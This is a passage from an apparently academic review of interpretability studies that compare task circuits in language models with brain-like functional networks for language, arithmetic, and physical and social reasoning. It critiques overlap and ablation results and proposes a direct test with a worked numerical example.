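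Hanna and colleagues raise another difficulty. If the circuit for one task can also do a second task, the second task has more than one sufficient set of units and may not need either of them. Neuroscientists call this degeneracy. If a module has to be both necessary and sufficient for its task, good transfer between formal tasks would be evidence against a separate module for each. But the argument only applies where transfer is high, since a circuit that recovers a tenth of a task's performance is hardly a second way of doing the task.

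### Language and arithmetic

Kisako and colleagues examined a single functional ability, arithmetic, which allowed them to control more closely what their tasks had in common. They used three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 2B. Their ten tasks fall into four groups:

- The calculation tasks are sums with three terms, written in digits or in words, and school word problems from a collection called GSM-Plus.
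- The conversion tasks turn an expression in digits into words, or the reverse, without calculating anything.
- The parsing tasks ask for the first term to calculate in an expression such as "6 + 2 * 5", and for the main word of the smallest phrase in a short sentence. For "many students study", the answer is "students".
- The formal tasks are agreement, gendered pronouns and hypernymy, much as in Hanna's study.

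Language and arithmetic are most likely to share a circuit in the parsing tasks, because both require working out which parts of a string belong together. Some evidence from people suggests such a link. In work by Nakai and Okanoya, cited by Kisako and colleagues, the structure of an arithmetic expression primed people for a similar structure in language.

For their main results, Kisako and colleagues kept the top 2.5 percent of edges for each task. Most circuits overlapped little. The only exceptions were the circuits for the two notations for sums and those for the two directions of conversion. They conclude that models may process language and arithmetic in largely separate circuits.

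Their detailed scores are less tidy. The table averages the cross-task faithfulness they list, before any adjustment for how well each task's own circuit does. "Sums" means the two calculation tasks in digits and in words, without the word problems:

| Model | Sums circuits on the other notation | Sums circuits on formal tasks | Formal circuits on sums | Formal circuits on each other's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
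| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.31 | −0.05 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

Circuits for sums can do almost nothing on the formal tasks, so the separation is clear in that direction. It is much weaker in the other direction: in the Qwen3 models, circuits for the formal tasks did about as well on sums as on each other's tasks, and their score on sums was about 40 percent of what the circuits for sums achieved.

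Unneeded edges in the fixed-size circuits may explain this. The separation between language and arithmetic in Qwen3 8B persisted, and perhaps became clearer, in the smallest circuits with a faithfulness above 0.85. These circuits are better evidence than the fixed-size ones. At the fixed size of 2.5 percent, the model's circuits for sums had a faithfulness of only about 0.6 on their own tasks, so the comparison left out part of the mechanism.

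The formal tasks don't form a very coherent group here either. In every model except Gemma, the agreement circuit had a faithfulness between 0.48 and 0.60 on pronouns, which also involve agreement. In every model except Llama, the hypernymy circuit scored 0.07 or less on subject-verb agreement. This again looks more like a mechanism for agreement than a network for all formal tasks.

### Parsing and copying

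The two parsing circuits could not do each other's tasks. In Qwen3 8B, the sentence circuit had a faithfulness of 0.18 on expressions, compared with 0.57 for the expression circuit. On sentences, the expression circuit had a faithfulness of 0.14, compared with 0.69 for the sentence circuit. Circuits for sums also did only part of the parsing task. Kisako and colleagues suggest that models may rely on memory or a collection of rules of thumb instead of working out the structure of an expression before they calculate. If so, language and arithmetic could be separate in these models because the models don't do arithmetic the way people do.

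The scores for parsing expressions are hard to trust, though. In Llama-3.1 8B, the agreement circuit scored 0.40 on this task, not far below the 0.51 of the task's own circuit. Subject-verb agreement is unlikely to help a model find the multiplication in "6 + 2 * 5". More likely, the agreement circuit scored this high because the test scores only the first token of the answer, which here means choosing "2" over "6". When the researchers scored whole answers in Qwen3 8B, most of the circuits for linguistic tasks did worse on parsing expressions.

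Kisako and colleagues count sentence parsing as a linguistic task, but in all five models its circuit did better on both conversion tasks than on any of the three formal tasks. In Qwen3 8B, the parsing circuit scored 0.47 on writing an expression in words and at most 0.10 on the formal tasks. The circuit for writing expressions in words scored 0.45 on parsing sentences, while the circuits for the formal tasks scored at most 0.03.

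Sentence parsing and conversion both require the model to find an item in the prompt and return it, either unchanged or in another notation. So, as in Hanna's study, some of the grouping may come from the operation rather than the subject. Another possibility is that sentence parsing is not a formal task. People can speak well without being able to name the main word of a phrase, and answering a question about grammar may be closer to solving a puzzle than to using grammar.

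The results also vary between models. When Kisako and colleagues compared the full clustering diagrams of each pair of models, the correlations were 0.95 to 0.98 among Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma, but only 0.45 to 0.59 between Llama and any other model. Low accuracy complicates some of the comparisons. No model answered more than 37 percent of the word problems correctly, and Qwen3 1.7B got 43 percent on agreement and 30 percent on hypernymy. The study used only English prompts and one method of finding circuits, EAP-IG.

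The same team, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, had used a different method and reached a different result for arithmetic in *大規模言語モデル内部における言語と計算領域の区分*, an earlier paper on the division between language and calculation in these models. They compared the positions of the model's internal vectors for different kinds of text. Arithmetic separated from ordinary language close to the input, but equations and word problems did not occupy the same region in any layer, so they proposed that the model has several regions for calculation and no universal one. Both results could be right, because vectors that lie far apart may still pass through some of the same edges. But a functional network defined by the vectors' positions would divide arithmetic more finely than the circuits do.

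### Whether form and function are the right categories

Both circuit studies assume that the distinction between formal and functional competence is sensible. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) reject it in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* and argue that finding specialized circuits would not justify it. They accept that a model probably uses different mechanisms for subject-verb agreement and medical diagnosis, since the tasks require different computations. But they argue that if the model learned medicine from text, its ability to diagnose came from language, whichever units produce the diagnoses. They also point out that models do better at many tasks when they write out their reasoning first.

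Lupyan and colleagues make the same case about people. Deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language have difficulty with theory of mind and spatial reasoning, and interfering with adults' use of language makes it harder for them to learn rules. Some people with aphasia also do worse on reasoning tests that involve no words. This last finding seems to conflict with evidence from patients who lose nearly all their language and can still solve problems in logic or arithmetic. Lupyan and colleagues answer that processes such as syntax become separate as people gain expertise, while the rest of thought continues to depend on what they learned through language.

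This objection is sound, but it concerns what a separation would mean, not whether one exists. An ability can depend on language to develop and still use its own units afterwards. Even if circuits for formal and functional tasks turned out to be completely separate, nobody could infer that the model would reason equally well without having learned from text.

A more serious problem for the circuit studies is that form and meaning may not be separable even in grammar. *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) gives the example "A group of students from New Zealand is/are crossing the street". Both verbs are possible because "group" is singular in form but refers to several people, so agreement here depends partly on meaning. Construction grammarians go further and treat grammatical patterns in general as pairings of form and meaning. If they are right,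 there may be no purely formal tasks, which could explain why formal circuits don't form a distinct group.

Language models do learn form and meaning separately, whether or not people do. *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) tested models trained on a human-scale amount of text on the construction in "He can't walk, let alone run". The models had learned its form but apparently not its meaning. The two kinds of competence also develop at different times. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) followed a model through training and found that its text became grammatically acceptable fairly abruptly, between 5 and 13 billion tokens, with no matching change in its scores on mathematics, world knowledge and commonsense reasoning.

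These findings support a distinction between two kinds of skill, but they are only weak evidence that the skills use different units. Children learn to add before they learn to multiply, but that doesn't prove that the two use different parts of the brain. A model could likewise write grammatically long before it can reason, because grammar is easier to learn from text, and still use many of the same units for both.

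Hanna and colleagues reply more directly that clustering by faithfulness scores grouped all five formal tasks together, even though the procedure had no information about which tasks were formal. An arbitrary distinction would probably not have reappeared in this way. They concede that their overlap results partly support critics who would reclassify hypernymy, but they find less support for rejecting the distinction altogether.

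That is a reasonable defence, but the same data also fit narrower categories. Agreement tasks share mechanisms more reliably than formal tasks in general do, and tasks that require the model to return something from the prompt share mechanisms even when one is about grammar and another about numbers. A model may have functional networks for abilities like these but none for formal competence as a whole. If so, we should expect low overlap between the circuits for agreement and hypernymy, and circuits and networks could still match closely at the narrower level.

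## Circuits across four cognitive domains

People rely on several brain networks for functional competence, so a model organized like the brain would use different circuits for different kinds of functional tasks. Han and colleagues therefore sorted functional tasks into domains by the brain network each task should engage in people, and compared these domains with each other and with language. They found much clearer groups than Hanna and colleagues did, although some of that clarity may come from how they chose their tasks and neurons.

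### Forty-six tasks in six models

Each task consists of matched pairs of prompts in which a small change reverses the answer:

| Domain | Network in people | Tasks | Example of a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Language | 8 | "Some customers know these": "men"; "Some customers know this": "man" |
| Mathematics and logic | Multiple demand | 20 (9 arithmetic, 4 logic, 7 code and algorithms) | "132 - 129 =": 3; "130 - 129 =": 1 |
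| Physical reasoning | Intuitive physics | 9 | A hollow rubber duck in the bath: "floats"; a heavy iron chain in a pool: "sinks" |
| Social reasoning | Theory of mind | 9 | "Ali just won the competition": "joyful"; "Ali just lost the competition": "sad" |

The six models come from the Mistral, Qwen2.5, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 families and have 24 to 123 billion parameters. All are instruction-tuned, meaning their developers trained them further to follow requests. For each model, the researchers used only pairs where it got both versions right, and they left out any task where it did so on fewer than 60 percent of pairs. Guessing would give 25 percent. All six models reached 60 percent on 29 of the 46 tasks, and average accuracy was similar across domains, from 81 percent in physical reasoning to 85 percent in mathematics and logic.

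The researchers scored hidden MLP neurons by attribution patching at the last token of the prompt and summed each neuron's scores over all the pairs in a task. They then kept the 0.1 percent of neurons with the highest positive scores, which is 1,311 neurons in the smallest model and 2,523 in the largest. They call each of these lists of neurons a circuit, although none includes attention heads.

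### Overlap and clustering

Two tasks from the same domain had an average IoU of 12.9 percent, compared with 3.0 percent for tasks from different domains. Because the lists are the same size, two tasks shared roughly 23 percent of their neurons within a domain and roughly 6 percent across domains. Random lists of this size would have an IoU of only 0.05 percent, so even tasks from different domains share far more neurons than expected by chance. In every model, the average IoU was higher within domains (11.1 to 14.2 percent) than between them (2.3 to 3.5 percent).

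Han and colleagues also grouped the tasks without using the domain labels. They linked each task to the five tasks it overlapped with most, ran hierarchical clustering and cut the result into four groups. These groups matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the average for random grouping. A clustering that put four of the mathematics and logic tasks in the social group and got everything else right would score about 0.75. The match is close, but because the researchers chose the number of groups, it does not show that the tasks naturally fall into four groups.

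The figures for individual domains are less uniform than the averages suggest:

| Domain | IoU within the domain | IoU with other domains | Accuracy lost on its other tasks | Accuracy lost on other domains | Accuracy lost when other domains' neurons are ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Mathematics and logic | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 | 1.9 |
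| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The third and fourth columns of results come from ablating the domain's own neurons. Language is the most clearly separate domain. The evidence for separation is weakest for social reasoning, because ablating neurons from other domains damaged social tasks almost half as much as ablating neurons from other social tasks did. Neither of the ablation differences for social reasoning was statistically significant.

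Most of the selected neurons in all four domains lie in the middle and late layers, but language also has many in the early layers. The researchers suggest that early language processing parses the input and passes it on to reasoning systems. The early neurons may instead reflect where the changed word stands in the prompt. In three of the eight language tasks, the word that differs between the two prompts is also the last word, as with "these" and "this" in the table of tasks. Early neurons at that position will respond differently because the word itself is different. In a sum that ends in an equals sign, the last token is the same in both versions, so a difference can appear there only after attention heads have brought in information about the numbers. The position of the changed word could also account for some of the separation between language and the other domains.

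### What the ablations changed

In the cross-task ablations, Han and colleagues altered one task's neurons while the model did another. When the prompt was "132 - 129 =", for instance, the altered neurons behaved as though it had been "130 - 129 =". Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

The 20 mathematics and logic tasks strongly influence the within-domain averages because they make up 190 of the 290 within-domain pairs. If each domain counts equally, the average loss falls from 25.9 to 19.1 points, and the average IoU within domains falls from 12.9 to 11.4 percent. The gap between within-domain and cross-domain pairs remains large either way.

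A more important qualification concerns the replacement values. Swapping in activations from the other version doesn't just remove information, it supplies evidence for the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5 32B, the researchers repeated the experiment with average activations and with zeros. In each cell below, the first number is the accuracy a domain's tasks lost when the neurons came from another task in the domain, and the second is the loss when they came from other domains:

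| Domain | Values from the other version | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.3 | 8.5 / 0.3 |
| Mathematics and logic | 32.9 / 1.5 | 8.0 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.4 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.7 | 1.8 / 0.9 | 3.7 / 1.3 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 3.3 | 1.9 / 1.0 | 1.5 / 0.8 |

The order is the same with every method, but replacing the neurons' activity with averages or zeros does much less damage. Losing the neurons for another physical task lowered the model's score by less than two points with averages and less than four with zeros. The models evidently use these neurons to carry the answer, because misleading signals there do a lot of harm. But the models can still solve most physical and social problems without them, so the neurons are not strictly necessary.

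AlKhamissi and colleagues pointed out that a model without its language network should fail at every task, since every task reaches it as text. Here, setting the neurons selected for a language task to zero lowered performance in the other domains by only 0.7 points, so these neurons can't be the ones the model needs to read the question. They seem to be involved in choosing a grammatical form, which is only one of the functions of the brain's language network.

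An informal test with Qwen2.5 32B suggests the same. The researchers asked how a rubber band left for days in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. With the top language neurons set to zero, the model still explained correctly that the heated band would pull back more weakly, but it made errors in grammar and word form. With the physical reasoning neurons set to zero, it wrote grammatical sentences but reached wrong conclusions. In people, neurologists would call this pattern a double dissociation. However, the test used only one question and one model, and it required removing 5 percent of the neurons, a setting at which the domains are much less distinct.

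### Shared meaning

Physical tasks mention objects and materials, and social tasks mention people and feelings, so neurons that respond to these topics could produce the same groups even if the model did no reasoning. The matched pairs guard against the simplest case, because a neuron that responds equally to any mention of water scores zero when both prompts mention water. Han and colleagues added two more checks.

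The first was to run the same analysis on GPT-2 small, which can do the language tasks but not the others. It preferred the right answer in both versions of 77 percent of the language pairs, but only 3 percent of the pairs in mathematics and logic, 5 percent in physical reasoning and 9 percent in social reasoning. The last three scores are below the 25 percent expected from guessing because GPT-2 usually gave the same answer to both versions. Its tasks still overlapped 2.67 times as much within domains as between them, but mostly because of the language tasks. Without them, the ratio was 1.57 and barely significant. The researchers conclude that the four groups appear only in models that can solve the problems.

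The comparison is useful, though weaker than they make it sound. They describe the grouping in GPT-2 as an order of magnitude weaker than in any large model. But their effect size, Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the values), was 0.37 in GPT-2 and at least 0.68 in the large models, so the grouping in GPT-2 was about half as strong as in the weakest large model. GPT-2 small also has only 36,864 hidden MLP neurons, so a list of 0.1 percent of them contains just 37. One shared neuron then raises the IoU by more than a percentage point, which makes any pattern noisier. GPT-2 also differs from the other models in size, training data and instruction tuning, as well as in ability. A large model tested early in training, before it could solve the problems, would be a better comparison.

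For the second check, the researchers measured how similar the prompts were in meaning and clustered the tasks by that instead. They used four measures, from simple word counts to SBERT, a model that represents whole sentences as vectors. None recovered the domains nearly as well as the neurons did:

| Basis of the clustering | Match with the four domains (adjusted Rand index) | Effect of domain on neuron overlap, allowing for similarity |
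|---|---|---|
| Neuron overlap | 0.78 | |
| SBERT sentence vectors | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| GloVe word vectors | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Weighted word counts | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 32B's own input vectors | 0.04 | 0.42 |

The last column comes from a regression that predicts the neuron overlap between two tasks from how similar their prompts are and whether the tasks belong to the same domain. Domain still had an effect with all four measures of prompt similarity, but the effect was only about a third as large with SBERT as with the other three. SBERT is the only one that represents the meaning of a whole sentence in context, so similarity in meaning doesn't fully explain the groups, although it probably explains part of them.

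All four measures also fail to account for the kinds of answers the tasks require. Six of the nine social tasks require a choice between something good and something bad, such as joy or sadness, pride or shame, helping or coercing, moral or immoral. Neurons that detect whether an event is pleasant could be important in all six without representing anyone's state of mind. Most of the mathematics and logic tasks, including some of the code tasks, have numerical answers, so their shared neurons may only help to write numbers, as those in Naganna and colleagues' study might.

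### How much the near-duplicates contribute

Many of the tasks are versions of one another. Eight of the nine arithmetic tasks are the same exercise with two or three numbers, in symbols or words, and with either addition and subtraction or multiplication and division. Three of the code tasks isolate conditionals, loops and list indexing, which all also appear in the two mixed code tasks. Seven of the nine physical tasks share a template in which the model reads two solved examples and labels a third. Five of the eight language tasks test agreement, three of them between a determiner and its noun.

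These tasks would probably overlap whether or not the model has a network for the whole domain. Kryvosheieva and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 46-task study, had already found that different kinds of syntactic agreement share units. To show that a domain is more than a few families of similar tasks, the 46-task study would need to report how much tasks of different types, such as arithmetic and logic, overlap. It reports that mathematics and computer code share substantially more neurons than mathematics and physical reasoning do, and its diagram of the overlaps shows links across task types, but it gives no average overlap for pairs of tasks of different types.

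The published averages can't show whether similar tasks alone account for the higher overlap within a domain. Of the 190 pairs in mathematics and logic, 63 join two tasks of the same type (arithmetic, logic, or code and algorithms) and 127 join different types. If the 127 had an average IoU of only 3.1 percent, the same as the domain's overlap with other domains, the other 63 would need to average about 37 percent to produce the domain's average of 14.2 percent. That is high but possible, since versions of a single task often overlap more than this in circuit studies. In language, if only the ten pairs of agreement tasks overlapped more than language tasks do with other domains, they would need an average IoU of about 26 percent to account for the whole effect.

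The clustering is better evidence that different types of task belong together. If arithmetic had formed its own group and the physical and social tasks had merged to keep the total at four, the index would have been 0.56 even with no other mistakes. A score of 0.78 suggests that most of the mathematics and logic tasks stayed in one group. The significance tests add less evidence than their tiny p-values suggest, because they compare the real domains with labels shuffled across individual tasks, which breaks up the families of near-duplicates. A grouping that put all the arithmetic with physics and all the code with social reasoning might also beat shuffled labels easily, just because it kept each family together.

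There are other reasons to doubt that language tasks share a single mechanism. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports a shared mechanism in the early and middle layers for filler-gap dependencies, in which a word such as "what" belongs to a position later in the sentence. It found no such mechanism for negative polarity, one of the eight language tasks in the 46-task study. If the model handles negative polarity separately, the language domain's average IoU of 9.9 percent could come from a group of agreement tasks whose circuits overlap heavily and a few tasks that overlap less with them.

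### The choice of contrast

The second prompt in each pair also affects which part of a task the neurons serve. One logic task reads, "If farmers are proud, then smart. If smart, then bold. Farmers are proud." One version then asks the model which of two statements is right, and the other asks which is wrong. Both versions require deducing that farmers are bold, so neurons that carry out this deduction may be equally active each time, which would give them a score near zero. Activity would differ in the neurons that register "right" or "wrong" and pick the matching statement.

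Three of the four logic tasks use this contrast, and two of the physical tasks do something similar. One pairs the question of whether a bottle or a brick is easier to stack with the question of which is harder. Both questions require the same physical knowledge and differ only in direction. For these tasks, the selected neurons may have more to do with comparing options than with logic or physics. The other seven physical tasks avoid this problem by changing the scene, for example from charcoal, which absorbs a torch's light, to a steel blade, which reflects it.

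### From domains to networks

Han and colleagues conclude that the models develop the same modular organization as the human brain. They argue that modularity may be a general feature of intelligent systems, since evolution and language model training are very different processes. One older explanation for specialized brain regions is that they save energy, because each task needs only a few active neurons. Training a language model doesn't penalize active neurons, so energy can't be the only reason for specialization. Han and colleagues propose that separate neurons prevent interference, both when several kinds of reasoning work on the same text and when learning one skill would otherwise overwrite another. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. One test would be to compare models trained under more and less interference.

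The two processes are also less independent than they look, because the models learned from text by people who already treat mathematics, physical events and feelings as different subjects and write about them differently. Those differences alone may favor separate neurons for each subject, in which case the separation would be better evidence about human writing than about intelligence in general.

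The parallel with the brain also depends on the task labels. The researchers ran no localizer on the models, so they can't say whether a theory of mind localizer would select the neurons in their social group. None of the nine social tasks uses the false-belief stories that such a localizer relies on. Only one concerns beliefs at all, asking whether someone who sees a candle in a bakery believes that it is there. The researchers mention a 2026 study by AlKhamissi's team that found neurons responding to contrasts for different kinds of reasoning, but that study didn't test whether those sets of neurons overlap or play a causal role.

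The researchers did not test sufficiency either. Every ablation left at least 95 percent of the hidden neurons and all the attention heads working normally. Nobody has corrupted everything outside one of these lists to see whether the model can still do the task. It almost certainly couldn't, because it would have no working attention heads to move information to the last token. The researchers also left out the effect of ablating a task's own neurons, reasoning that some effect was certain, so nobody can calculate specificity from their results.

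*Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* draws a looser parallel with brains. Its network analysis, which links cognitive skills to parts of the model, found distinct clusters but not the highly localized specialization of some biological systems. The paper compares the models with the more distributed brains of birds and small mammals. A lesion study of language models likewise found that the types of aphasia it examined were highly entangled. These studies used different methods and can't refute the 46-task result, but they are a reason to consider comparisons other than the human brain.

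### Why Hanna and colleagues found little grouping

The two studies reach different conclusions about location, so it is tempting to assume that language tasks overlapped more in one than in the other. In fact, language tasks overlapped slightly less in the study that found clear groups:

| | Han and colleagues | Hanna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Six instruction-tuned models, 24 to 123 billion parameters | Five base models, 2 to 8 billion parameters |
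| Main unit | Hidden MLP neurons at the last token | Edges at all tokens |
| Size of each set | Fixed at 0.1% of neurons | Smallest set with a faithfulness of 0.85, on average 0.4% to 4.8% of edges |
| IoU between language tasks | 0.10 (mean) | 0.15 (median) |
| IoU between language tasks and others | 0.01 (mean) | 0.11 (median) |
| IoU expected by chance | 0.0005 | About 0.01 |

The raw values aren't strictly comparable because the units differ. But the larger discrepancy is in how much language tasks share with other tasks. In the 46-task study they share almost nothing, while in the circuit study they share nearly as much with functional tasks as with each other. An explanation therefore mainly has to account for the lack of overlap between domains in the 46-task study.

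The size of the sets is the explanation with the best support, because Han and colleagues varied it themselves:

| Neurons kept per task | IoU within domains | IoU between domains | Ratio | IoU expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 | 2.6% |

As the lists grow, the overlap between domains rises much more than the overlap within them. The researchers note that larger sets overlap more by chance, but chance accounts for only about a quarter of the 10.2 percent. The rest must come from neurons of middling importance that serve several domains. Ablation showed the same trend in Qwen2.5 32B. Removing 5 percent of neurons lowered task scores by 43 points when the neurons came from the task's own domain and by 17 when they came from another. A circuit that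 must do a task by itself needs these general-purpose neurons as well as the specialized ones, so a study of faithful circuits should find weaker groups than a study of the highest-scoring neurons.

But general-purpose units can't be the whole explanation, because the overlap Hanna and colleagues found barely fell without the MLP connections common to all their circuits. Either many general-purpose units appear in only some of the circuits, or the two studies also differ in some other way.

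The type of unit is one possible explanation. Hanna and colleagues repeated their analysis with neurons and still found no division in overlap, so smaller units alone don't produce one. But their neurons are dimensions of a component's output, and two tasks could share these while using different hidden neurons. Their neuron circuits also took up a much larger share of the model than their edge circuits did, closer to that of the component circuits, which contained about a quarter of the model. At that size, hidden neurons might not have shown clear groups either. Their test therefore doesn't rule out an effect of using very small sets of hidden neurons.

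Model size has less support as an explanation. Among the six large models, the ratio of overlap within domains to overlap between them doesn't rise with size. It was 3.5 in the 24-billion-parameter model, 5.9 in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and 4.3 in the 123-billion-parameter model. Li and Subramani also found hidden neurons that were quite specific to their tasks in models of only 2.6 to 4.0 billion parameters, though they couldn't tell from six tasks whether such neurons group by domain in models of that size. Instruction tuning is an unlikely explanation, since both teams cite earlier evidence that it mostly preserves existing circuits.

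The choice of tasks could greatly affect the results, but neither team has tested this. Hanna and colleagues chose formal tasks that cover different abilities, with one task each for most phenomena, while the 46-task study by Han and colleagues has several versions of many tasks. Hanna and colleagues' functional tasks also mixed mathematics, world knowledge and keeping track of a situation, which we wouldn't expect the brain to handle in one network. This mix explains why the functional circuits didn't form a group, but not why formal circuits overlapped with them so much. The two studies do share some tasks, since Han and colleagues took theirs for hypernymy and invented plurals from the earlier study. Running both methods on the same tasks in the same models would separate the effect of the tasks from the effect of the units. The 46-task study is recent, and there seems to be no published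 replication or reply yet.

The findings may also be compatible. In the circuit study, formal tasks did form a group by cross-task faithfulness, which gives more weight to important units. Keeping only the top 0.1 percent of neurons gives the rest no weight. A model could have a few influential neurons that differ by domain and a much larger set that many domains share. A localizer might find only the influential neurons, while a faithful circuit would need both sets.

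## What evidence would settle the question

So far, researchers have compared circuits with other circuits, and localizer units with random or unresponsive units. No published study seems to have directly tested whether circuits and functional networks coincide by finding a network with a localizer, finding a circuit in the same model, and counting the units they share.

The closest work concerns languages rather than tasks. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) looked for hidden MLP neurons that serve Chinese or English in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They first ranked the neurons by activation multiplied by a gradient, to estimate how much each neuron matters when the model predicts text in that language. They also ranked them by the difference in activation between the two languages, much as a localizer does. They then set the top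 neurons to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted new sentences in each language.

With the gradient ranking, removing the Chinese neurons harmed Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but removing the English neurons harmed English significantly more than Chinese in only five. Wu and colleagues tried the activation ranking in nine models, and removing a language's neurons harmed that language more than the other in seven models for Chinese and seven for English. They describe this as a reversal, though on these counts the difference between the languages disappears. The two rankings must have picked partly different neurons, since removing them had different effects, so it is risky to assume that a localizer finds the same neurons as a causal method. But they don't report how many neurons the lists share, and the neurons that matter for Chinese text in general are not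 a circuit for one task.

### The direct test

A direct test needs a model that does the tasks well and one kind of unit for both methods. Neurons in the sense of single dimensions of a component's output vector would suit it, because they cover attention heads as well as MLP blocks. Researchers can measure how these neurons respond to sentences and nonwords before the output enters the residual stream. Jamaa and colleagues also recommend applying localizers to activations inside each layer, not only to the layer's output. The test could go like this:

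1. Find the language network with one half of the sentences and nonwords, and check it on the other half. Selection exaggerates selectivity. In one of Wu's models, the neurons most selective for a concept such as Paris had a selectivity score of about 6 on the examples used to choose them and about 2 on new ones.
2. Repeat this with networks of several sizes. Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected 1 percent of units for each grammatical phenomenon, and most of these sets had little in common. Ten sets with no overlap would fill 10 percent of the model, so a network fixed at 1 percent could not contain them all.
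3. Find circuits for tasks that played no part in the localizer. Some should be language tasks, such as agreement and plurals of invented nouns. Others should involve no sentences, such as sums in digits or repeating a random token.
4. Extract each circuit several times from separate samples of prompts, because one extraction may return only one of many faithful circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest keeping the elements that appear in most runs.
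5. Identify a common core, meaning the units that the circuits for the tasks without sentences share. Units shared by every task in English are a poor choice, since they might belong to the language network.
6. Build control networks. For each unit in the language network, pick an unselective one from the same layer and type of component, with activations of similar size and spread. AlKhamissi and colleagues drew their random controls from all the remaining units, which matched the number of units but not their layers or magnitudes.
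7. Count the overlap, then ablate the network, ablate the circuit's units outside the network and the core, and run each task on the network plus the core alone. Do the same with the control networks.

Matching the controls for magnitude addresses most of the concern that a localizer picks outlier neurons. The core is included because a localizer cancels out the general-purpose parts, which even a perfect language network would need to get from a prompt to an answer.

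Researchers should test each neuron with two replacement values: its activation on the corrupted prompt, and its average activation over varied text that includes nonwords. The first value alone would leave a language neuron working normally if the neuron is equally active for "The keys" and "The key".

Researchers should work out in advance how small an effect their test can detect. Bayat Makou's comparison of circuits for common and rare words had an 80 percent chance of finding an advantage only if the advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. Without such a figure, a finding of "no damage" might only mean that the test used too few prompts.

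### What each answer predicts

The four possible answers lead to different results. In this table, the overlap and the circuit's "other units" leave out the common core:

| Answer | Overlap of language circuits with the network | Ablating the network | Ablating the circuit's other units | Running the task on the network plus the core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They coincide | Circuits lie almost wholly inside and together cover most of the network | Language tasks fail | Little effect | Works |
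| Circuits are nested | Circuits lie almost wholly inside, but much of the network stays uncovered | Language tasks fail | Little effect | Works |
| Circuits cut across | Each circuit is partly inside and partly outside | The task suffers | The task suffers | Fails |
| Circuits share only general-purpose parts | No more than with control networks | No more harm than ablating control networks | The task fails | Fails |

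The interventions can't distinguish coincidence from nesting, because both predict that the network is necessary and that no other specialized part of the model is. Only coverage, the share of the network that the circuits together include, can distinguish them, and it depends on how many tasks researchers try. Five language circuits might cover a fifth of a network that fifty would cover completely. Researchers would therefore need to see whether coverage keeps rising as they add new kinds of tasks or levels off well short of the whole network.

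Researchers can also check the two ablations against the run on the network plus the core. If ablating the circuit's other units doesn't hurt performance, those units may be unimportant or may have backups elsewhere. Running the task on only the network and the core also removes any backups outside them, so success there is stronger evidence that the circuit's other units are not needed.

### A worked example

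Suppose a model has 100,000 neurons, again meaning dimensions of component outputs. The localizer selects 1,000 of them, the agreement circuit contains 200, and 60 neurons belong to both:

shared neurons expected by chance = 1,000 × 200 / 100,000 = 2

recall of the circuit by the network = 60 / 200 = 0.30

IoU = 60 / (1,000 + 200 − 60) = 60 / 1,140 = 0.05

The IoU could never exceed 0.20 with sets of these sizes, so its low value doesn't show that the two have almost nothing in common. The overlap is 30 times what random draws would give, but it may still be unremarkable. If matched control networks share 50 neurons with the circuit on average, most of the 60 shared neurons are there because both methods favour certain layers or very active neurons. If the controls share only 5, the localizer has found something relevant to agreement.

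This circuit isn't nested in this network, since 140 of its neurons lie outside. But recall depends on which neurons researchers exclude as part of the common core. Suppose 90 of those 140 neurons belong to the core and none of the 60 shared neurons do. Excluding the core leaves 110 neurons in the circuit, 60 of which are in the network, so recall rises from 0.30 to 0.55 even though the model hasn't changed. Researchers should therefore define the core before they look at the overlap.

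Whether the network does the work of agreement is a separate matter. The next table gives two invented sets of results, both compatible with exactly the same overlap. Each number is the share of the model's normal performance that remains, measured in the same way as faithfulness:

| Intervention | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the 1,000 network neurons | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Ablate 1,000 matched control neurons | 0.90 | 0.90 |
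| Ablate the circuit's 50 other neurons | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Run agreement on the core alone | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Run agreement on the core plus matched controls | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Run agreement on the core plus the network | 0.80 | 0.05 |

A researcher who knew only the overlap could not distinguish model A from model B. In model A, agreement depends on the network and needs little else beyond the core, so the circuit is effectively nested in the network even though the network contains only 30 percent of it. In model B, the neurons the localizer selected are no more necessary for agreement than the control neurons, and agreement relies on 50 neurons that the localizer missed.

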